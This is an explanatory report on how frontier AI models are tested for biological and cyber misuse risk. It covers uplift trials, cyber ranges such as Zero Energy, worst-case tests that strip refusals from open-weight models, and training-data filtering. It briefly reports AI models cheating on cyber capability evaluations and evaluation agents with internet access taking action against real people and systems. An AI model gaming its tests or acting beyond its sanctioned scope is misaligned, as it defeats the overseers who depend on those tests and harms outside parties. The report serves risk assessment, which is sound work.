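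In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four other SecureBio scientists (2026) argue that “tacit knowledge” covers very different things, from routine manual skills that a beginner can learn in days or weeks to the judgement needed to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, which takes years to develop. They say basic skills are enough for the simplest kinds of biological misuse, so the rarity of expert judgement offers less protection than people assume. As evidence that basic skills are common, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international synthetic biology competition each year.

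Those students had teachers, unlike the participants in Active Site's trial, so the figures show that many people can learn laboratory skills when somebody corrects their mistakes, but not that people can learn them alone. The trial gives mixed evidence on that. More than half of the participants without AI succeeded at one task that experts had expected to be hard because it depends on hand skills that people usually learn from a mentor. On some other tasks, far fewer participants succeeded than the researchers had predicted.

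The reanalysis that SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026 suggests a simpler cause, that the models were often wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the task on which the group with AI had done slightly worse than the other group. They looked at a planning decision that participants had to make before the practical work, and on which a model should have been able to advise them correctly. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people with AI who reached this decision had chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, so lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

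Participants' notebooks showed that many people counted as correct had listed the right choice among several and then used a wrong one. By their last attempt, 31 of the 60 people with AI were following a plan that could not have worked. The 12 who succeeded were all among the other 29, who had a workable plan, so the success rate in that group was 41%. More people with AI therefore failed with an unworkable plan (31) than with a workable one (17).

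The 41% may overstate the average novice's practical skills, because people who chose a workable plan were perhaps more able in other ways too. Even so, 17 of those 29 failed or ran out of time, so sound advice was not enough. Limited practical skill and bad advice both seem to have held people back, and the reanalysis shows that the original count hid much of the effect of bad advice.

Models that give better advice should provide more uplift if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but would change little if the main obstacle was novices' lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift than the old one.

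Automation may eventually make hand skills matter less. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, kept it supplied and dealt with some breakdowns. The scientists who built it did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work, so the example shows a direction of development but not the amount of uplift.

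### The missing trial

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, who expected about 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in such a trial, only slightly more than in 2025. The forecasters did not have the results of the reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect a higher figure.

Findings about language models also tend to go out of date quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reran the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using newer models. The effect had largely disappeared for 44% of the findings and weakened considerably for another 34%. Most of the effects that disappeared involved mistakes that newer models no longer make. Queen and Zou could rerun the original tests on newer models, but repeating a laboratory trial requires new novices.

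Finding people who can organise a trial like Active Site's is harder than finding the money, according to one of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million. By the co-author's figures, the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to develop and another well-known set of biology questions cost $2.9 million. Such trials are also slow, and developers launched four new frontier models while this one was under way.

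One proposal is to run large trials about every six months and rely on automated tests in between. A trial could cover several models at once, since most of the costs are fixed, but dividing the same number of participants among more models would leave smaller groups and reduce the already low statistical power. Trials with teams of experts, which would be relevant to the higher thresholds for new weapons, would be even harder to organise, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

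METR's proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds substantial uplift. For an open-weight model, the result would have to come before release, and Active Site's trial took a four-person team more than a year.

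## Tests of hacking ability

Hacking is much quicker to test than biology because a model can carry out an entire cyber attack on computers that testers have set up, but it can't handle laboratory equipment. Active Site's laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest simulated network in four days in November 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. However, testing a model alone doesn't measure how much it helps a person.

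Testers mainly use three kinds of test. Short tasks check one skill at a time. Exploit-development tests measure how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Cyber ranges test whether the model can combine many steps to take over a whole network.

### Short tasks

AISI has a suite of 96 short tasks, each a self-contained security problem, and uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the 70 tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them.

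| Level | Experience a person typically needs | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The levels make a score easier to interpret, but the top level, expert, has only eight tasks. Solving one more of them raises a model's score at that level by 12.5 percentage points, which makes the model look considerably better.

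No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Soon afterwards, the technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had narrowly beaten Mythos Preview with 71.4%, which is lower than AISI's original figure for Mythos Preview. AISI presumably changed the tasks or recalculated the scores in between. A gap of two or three points between models on this suite means very little.

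Short tasks are inexpensive and easy to grade, but they give the model a clearly stated puzzle with a known solution, which real attackers don't get. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that a model may have seen published solutions in training. It may also find an illegitimate shortcut to the answer. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

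The best models can also solve nearly all the tasks in some sets of short tasks. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra around its release in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on individual challenges in two areas, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% and 85%. In a third area, avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%.

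### Exploit development

ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, measures a narrower and more advanced skill. Each of its 41 tasks is based on a real flaw from after 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The tester gives the model the flaw, and the model tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The benchmark records how many milestones the model reaches on the way to full control of the targeted program.

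Overall scores include credit for partial progress, so they may not show whether a model ever produces a complete exploit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports overall scores and complete exploits separately. In July 2026 the strongest models reached the final milestone on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 32% overall but never reached that milestone.

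ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw to exploit, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one. The browser's developers have already fixed these flaws, so an exploit for one threatens only people who haven't updated their software.

By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's published results, reports that it scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The security vendor MindFort describes OpenAI's original run as covering 20 flaws, so the 100% may not refer to the full set of 41. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have read about the older ones in training, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. The 39.0% figure is probably more useful for judging danger, because attackers gain most from flaws that many people haven't yet patched.

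### One scale for many tests

Different models have often been given different tests, so their percentage scores are hard to compare. CAISI therefore combines results into a single rating with an approach inspired by item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solved which tasks. A model that solves half of a hard set then gets a higher rating than one that solves half of an easy set.

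A gain of 400 points on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. In the simplest version of such a model,

odds of success = 10^((model's rating − task's difficulty) / 400).

If the model's rating equals the task's difficulty, the odds of success are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. If the rating is 400 points higher, the odds are 10 to 1, and the chance is 10/11, or about 91%. At 800 points higher, the chance is about 99%. A gain of 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which raises a 50% chance to 64%. Chess ratings use the same arithmetic.

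The same gain in points raises a model's success rate by different amounts depending on where it starts. An extra 400 points raises a 10% chance of solving a task to 53%, but a 90% chance only to about 99%. On a percentage scale, progress seems to slow as models approach full marks, even if they are improving as fast as before. The combined scale corrects for this as long as the model still fails some tasks. Once it solves them all, the data can set only a minimum for its rating.

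A single rating also treats hacking as one ability. Irregular's results suggest it is more than one, since GPT-6 Astra improved by 15 points in one area but by only one point at avoiding detection. A rating is less certain when CAISI has tested the model on only one kind of task, as with Kimi K3, whose rating came from ExploitBench alone. The scale can show that one model is well ahead of another, but no point on it corresponds to serious harm, so somebody still has to decide what rating is dangerous.

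### Cyber ranges

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out an entire attack. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must gain full control of it without human help.

AISI reports how often a model finishes and how many steps it completes on average. The average shows progress long before any model finishes, but the steps come in a fixed order, so if a model gets stuck halfway, its ability on the later steps goes untested. On another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site, Mythos Preview first got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. It is also hard to tell whether a stalled model lacked a security skill or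 lost track of a long task.

As with the sequence of laboratory tasks, small gains at each step greatly increase the chance of completing the whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its runs, and a 98.9% chance to finish 70%.

### Token budgets and repeated attempts

A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually stop it after a fixed number of them. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its 70-task subset, up to 50 million on the harder tasks it gave Mythos Preview, and 100 million on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones as it approached the limit, so AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens.

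AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the cap changes how able a model seems and how fast the field appears to advance. The Decoder reports that success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 percent in the study, with notable gains in cybersecurity. Newer models benefited more from larger budgets, so a low cap hides more of their ability and makes progress look slower than it is.

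AISI's best-known measure of progress is the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that in November 2025 the institute thought the time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost six times a year. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which is fairly low. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

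AISI gives a model several attempts at each task and reports the average success rate, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But attempts are rarely independent. A model that averages 30% might solve three of ten tasks every time and never solve the other seven, so retrying would not help. A failed attempt on a real network can also alert its owner, which makes the next attempt harder.

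Most attackers could afford to make more attempts. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. A developer that relies on a low score to rule out danger should therefore check that a larger token budget no longer raises the score.

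### From April to December 2026

Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. Mythos Preview then finished it in three of ten runs and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten runs, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones six times out of ten and solved Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to solve. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones.

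AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped to build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design. Zero Energy's builders tried to leave no route for the model to find, whereas the builders of The Last Ones had deliberately left one. The models attempting Zero Energy received only a goal.

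On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the new range in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
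| Cooling Tower (May) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (by July) | Best closed model | 7 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it, rather than an AI with a human attacker.

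AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments to check them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This matters for interpreting the result because a model that only reuses known methods should do badly on a network designed to resist them.

A configuration error in the range made the task easier. AISI had meant the models to start outside the company's protected systems, but the error let them reach some internal systems from the beginning, though without login details. AISI says this in effect gave them the starting position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in. If the error affected the tests of all three models, it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and the two newer models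 succeeded. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Zero Energy was meant to stay difficult for some time, but the two best models already differ on it only in time and cost. AISI also can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The results show a large advance between April and December, but not its exact size.

### What the ranges leave out

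The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it does not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Zero Energy closed part of that gap with stronger security and automated protection on its machines. It still had no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a real security team time to cut off the attacker's access if it noticed the attack. The lack of security staff matters more because avoiding detection is the area in which Irregular's test showed almost no improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

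The network's software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had turned off one standard protection that didn't work properly in the simulation. The network had no cloud services or real users and was smaller than most company networks. This could make an attack harder, because a model had fewer ways in, or easier, because it had less to search through.

AISI kept the models off the internet. In an earlier cyber evaluation, agents with internet access had taken action against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then introduced live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. Such precautions can lower a model's score by taking away tools that a real attacker would have.

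AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets, better software around the model or a human guide could all improve them. That floor applies only inside the range, and the models might do worse against a company with an alert security team.

In September, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that its success did not extend to "fully hardened" targets, meaning those with the strongest protection. Three months later, AISI reported that the same model had solved a hardened network every time. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two testers used different targets and the configuration error helped AISI's models. "Hardened" also has no agreed meaning. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges limited consensus on what counts as best practice in security, although several developers' thresholds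 depend on it.

### Autonomous success and help to a person

AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Tests on a cyber range have no control group of people working without the model, so their results can't be converted directly into uplift.

A model that fails a test on a cyber range may still be a great help to some attackers. Suppose an attack has ten stages and a model can do all of them except the sixth. On the range, it would complete five stages and fail. An expert who could do the sixth stage in one hour, but would need 40 hours for the other nine, would have to work for only one hour with the model instead of 41 without it. A novice who couldn't do the sixth stage would still fail. The model would get a single score on the range, even though it would give the expert a large uplift and the novice none.

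A successful run is more directly relevant to novices, because a person who can leave the whole attack to the model needs much less skill. That person still has to obtain the model without its safeguards, choose a target, gain any initial access that the test provided, and make use of the result. People can also make a capable model perform worse. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using AI often scored lower than the models did alone, but a hacker can avoid this problem by letting the model work alone.

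Measuring uplift properly would require a controlled trial comparing how often novices complete an attack on a practice network, such as The Last Ones, with and without the model. The difference between the two completion rates would be more informative than their ratio, which would be undefined if no novice succeeded unaided.

Even large uplift wouldn't show how much harm would follow. A June 2026 review by the research organisation Epoch AI describes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair warning against predicting disaster from a benchmark score, but it is weak evidence about the models' underlying ability, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards that testers switch off.

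### Linking tests to thresholds

According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report, a model meets most of its members' cyber thresholds if it can either significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carry out a whole attack without human help. Testing a model on a cyber range directly measures whether it can attack without human help, but only indirectly measures how much it could help people with limited expertise.

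To connect tests with thresholds, the Forum recommends starting from a threat model. The developer specifies who might attack, what they want to damage, what resources they have and the sequence of steps they would need to complete. It then identifies the steps that stop most attackers today and chooses tests that show whether the model removes these bottlenecks. A high score on a skill that attackers already have would then matter little.

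The report lists five abilities that may indicate a model has reached a threshold: planning an attack, discovering an unknown flaw, developing complex malicious software, extending access within a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. For each, the developer asks whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. Most of the results above lack this comparison. ExploitBench measures what a model does with a flaw but not whether it can discover one, and the ranges provide little evidence about planning because the testers have already chosen the target.

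Zero Energy comes closest to the fifth ability, and AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber. The same evidence would be less decisive under one of Meta's thresholds. As the Forum lists it, that threshold concerns a model that can take over a corporate-scale network protected by best practice, such as full security updates. Zero Energy was smaller and lacked the latest updates, so Meta could reasonably ask for another test before deciding.

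The Forum recommends basing the decision on several tests and other evidence. It doesn't propose a pass mark, and admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is sufficient. Developers also use different tools and prompts in their tests, so one company's score may not be comparable with another's.

Most thresholds focus on people with little skill and give little coverage to experienced, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model but could do more damage with it. The thresholds could also miss the combined harm from thousands of novices, whom a model might help to carry out attacks that are each too small to count as severe but together overwhelm defenders. A range measures one attack at a time, so the developer would also need to estimate how many people are likely to try.

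## Worst-case tests before weights are released

People who download a model's weights can remove its refusals or train it further in a hazardous field, so testing only the release version reveals little about the versions they may later use. In a worst-case test, the developer makes such changes itself before release and measures how capable the altered model becomes.

An altered copy of a model can score much higher than the original. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on long-form questions about biological threats. The model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while an altered copy scored above the estimated expert level of 20%.

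Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, and only OpenAI had reported one. But removing refusals is common. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* counts hundreds of copies of gpt-oss made since its release with refusals removed.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing and released it in August. For the worst-case test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

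OpenAI made altered copies of the model for biology and for cybersecurity because it thought further training might plausibly bring the model to its High threshold in these fields, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also tracks AI self-improvement, but judged the model too far from High in that field for extra training to matter.

Wallace and colleagues compared the copies with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High in both fields, so a copy weaker than o3 should be too. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see how much it would add to what attackers could already download.

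In biology, the altered copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. The altered copy was generally the strongest open model, but on most of OpenAI's tests at least one other open model already came close to the unaltered gpt-oss.

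In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference, and the copy still scored below o3 on every test. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, rather than a lack of security knowledge.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", but that they did not aim to settle how risky the release was overall.

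In the abstract of the version presented at a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues (2026) changed this wording to say that the results led them to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The original sentence reported what the company did with the results. A judgement about harm is a bigger claim, because the study measured test scores, not harm.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under an agreement that required OpenAI's approval for anything METR published about it. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones.

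METR's account also suggests that o3 was not far below High. The model had already outscored experts on three of four biology tests, so its rating seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, which asks a model to find errors in laboratory protocols. It also scored below experts on a newer troubleshooting test. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders could therefore see that the altered copy was generally no better than o3, but not how far o3 was from the threshold. By then OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

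OpenAI gave extra training only to its own model, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead over its open rivals. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better training material and tools might have produced a more capable copy. The test also assumed an attacker with limited resources. It did not cover METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result, which others could misuse.

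### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines released the open-weight model Inkling on July 15, 2026, and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on July 30. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company explains how it decided that the releases were safe.

Its internal tests covered CBRN and cyber, general misuse, and harmful requests made through text, images and sound in 17 languages. In the hazardous fields, it tested what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI tested CBRN and cyber, and its work is the only one of the four directly relevant to the thresholds discussed here. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research at deception and sabotage.

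Thinking Machines also trained variants of both models to comply with harmful requests. It reports that these variants gave no additional help with CBRN or cyber tasks and performed about as well as other open-weight models. The company describes this as a study of worst-case capabilities, but it mentions only removing refusals, whereas OpenAI had also tried to make its model better at the hazardous subjects. The Inkling test is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's about what a skilled attacker could produce.

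Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, but it did not publish the scores behind that conclusion. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports how reliably Inkling refuses harmful requests, but gives no results for its CBRN or cyber abilities, with or without refusals. Neither document names the open models used for comparison in those tests. The programmer Willison wrote in *Inkling* (2026), a post published the day after the release, that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US developers.

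The conclusion is still plausible. In the model card's own figures, GLM 5.2, a rival open-weight model, scored higher than Inkling on all seven tests of reasoning and coding, in one case by 82.7% to 63.8%. A model that is weaker in general is probably also weaker in hazardous fields, though not always.

Thinking Machines says it is "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability. It also considered whether Inkling would make an existing dangerous capability easier to use, for instance because people can customise it or it handles images and sound. Two models with the same score can differ a good deal in how many people can run them. Inkling needs a cluster of expensive chips, while Inkling-Small has less than a third as many parameters.

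### How small additions accumulate

Both companies relied partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what public models and tools already pose. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief and a research paper that applied this idea to open models. According to the paper, analysts should specify the threat, examine the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and show what a release would add. They should then consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions.

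The argument is strong for a single release. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects hardly anybody and deprives researchers and small companies of its benefits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would therefore require the most testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones and much less for those far behind. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

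The argument becomes much weaker when one developer after another uses it. Suppose each release raises some risk by 5% over the level left by the previous one. After ten releases, the risk has grown by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no developer added more than 5%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real increases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the same pattern and concludes that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk so that they can judge each addition against it.

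Imprecise tests make it harder to notice small increases adding up. Some of OpenAI's results for gpt-oss had confidence intervals several percentage points wide. If each increase is smaller than the margin of error, ten developers in a row can honestly report no clear difference from the previous model, while the total rises by more than half.

A company can also make the added risk of each release look smaller by releasing models more often. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out that an increase in risk too large to accept all at once can become acceptable when split across several releases. The post suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would at least make more sense, though its author had not seen anyone propose one.

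Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. With an absolute limit, developers also know when to stop. For example, they might agree to keep an attack's success rate, now 2%, from exceeding 3%. If each release raised the rate by 5% of its current value, eight releases would bring it to 2.95%. The ninth would add only 0.15 percentage points, but the rate would then be 3.10%, which is over the limit.

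The ninth developer could correctly reply that stopping its release would achieve little, since the eight earlier models remain available and its own adds hardly more than they did. This is why a limit has to be in place well before open models get near it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with other models as one useful measure, but calls it a "slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on how much each adds to the previous one.

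The baseline can also rise suddenly. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* accepts marginal risk as a sensible measure in general, but warns that a single company with weak safeguards could lead many others to lower theirs at the same time. Google's framework already allows marginal-risk comparisons. If the model with weak safeguards had open weights, the rise in the baseline would be permanent, and every later model of similar ability would appear to add almost no risk.

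A better reply is that the total need not rise if society's defences improve between releases. If a model finds software flaws, for example, companies can fix them before a similar model becomes available to everyone. Thinking Machines wants to use staged releases for this purpose. A developer would first offer limited API access, then allow monitored general use and fine-tuning on its own servers, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. The company admits it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each step, or how to measure whether society is ready.

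*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least make clear whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. OpenAI's case for gpt-oss used both a threshold and a comparison with other open models, though it kept the threshold's details private. The published case for Inkling uses only the comparison. Wallace and colleagues had warned against this in 2025 because a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels without any single release being a clear jump.

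### Filtering the training data

Altered copies would be less worrying if the original model had never learned the dangerous material. Developers can try to achieve this by filtering hazardous text out of the data before pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. They measured the effect of filtering with a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons, which they first had to clean up because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option questions.

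On one version of the cleaned-up test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Filtering also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as safeguards added after pretraining, but retraining a small model is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing. An attacker would also need suitable data and some skill in machine learning, which may be greater obstacles than the cost.

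Maiwald and colleagues experimented on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Developers usually release these models with open weights. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged.

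The effect of filtering grew with model size. Larger unfiltered models were better at predicting how mutations affect proteins. With the same increase in size, filtered models improved 99% as much as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins (95% interval 13% to 60%). However, one virus family accounted for most of the measured loss, so the average is weak evidence about the others. The safeguard was also easy to reverse, since further training restored the lost performance at a cost of about $80 for the largest model.

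*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removed small pieces of text instead of whole documents, also found that filtering works better in larger language models. If that trend continues, filtering could be quite effective in the largest models, where it matters most. But these experiments used small models. Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, is more than a hundred times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models.

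The evidence from gpt-oss, a much larger model, is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological text out of its training data and reduced the amount of some other biological material. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Casper and colleagues count this as a failure of filtering, but add that developers disclose too little about what they remove for a precise comparison with other studies. Wallace and colleagues also inferred, more hopefully, that if having less biological text made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by putting it back.

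A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding another kind of safeguard helped, but no combination withstood every attack they tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may offer little uplift in such cases. This argument is less convincing for beginners. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had internet access throughout, but were still about three and a half times as accurate when they also had AI.

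Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering may be least suited to hacking, because attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

Filtering looks more promising for biology. Thinking Machines suggests that much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model can learn only from particular documents. But it concedes that a capable model might work out what the filter removed. If so, filtering could become less effective as models get better at reasoning, which would reverse the trend seen in the small models.

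## Outside tests of open-weight models after release

The developers of the strongest open-weight models have published little about how much those models could help an attacker. Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It reported no cyber benchmark results, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and published no safety framework, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Most public evidence about the model's dangerous abilities therefore comes from people who tested it after its release. Their results show defenders what attackers can now run and give the next developer a baseline for judging marginal risk.

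### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI calculates the gap by finding a leading closed model that scored about the same as the open one and counting the months between their releases.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The 4- and 7-month gaps come from two kinds of test, so they are not a margin of error. AISI gives the network result less weight, partly because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

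AISI also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the best closed models in cyber. DeepSeek's gap on that test was therefore more than seven months, which is outside AISI's headline range.

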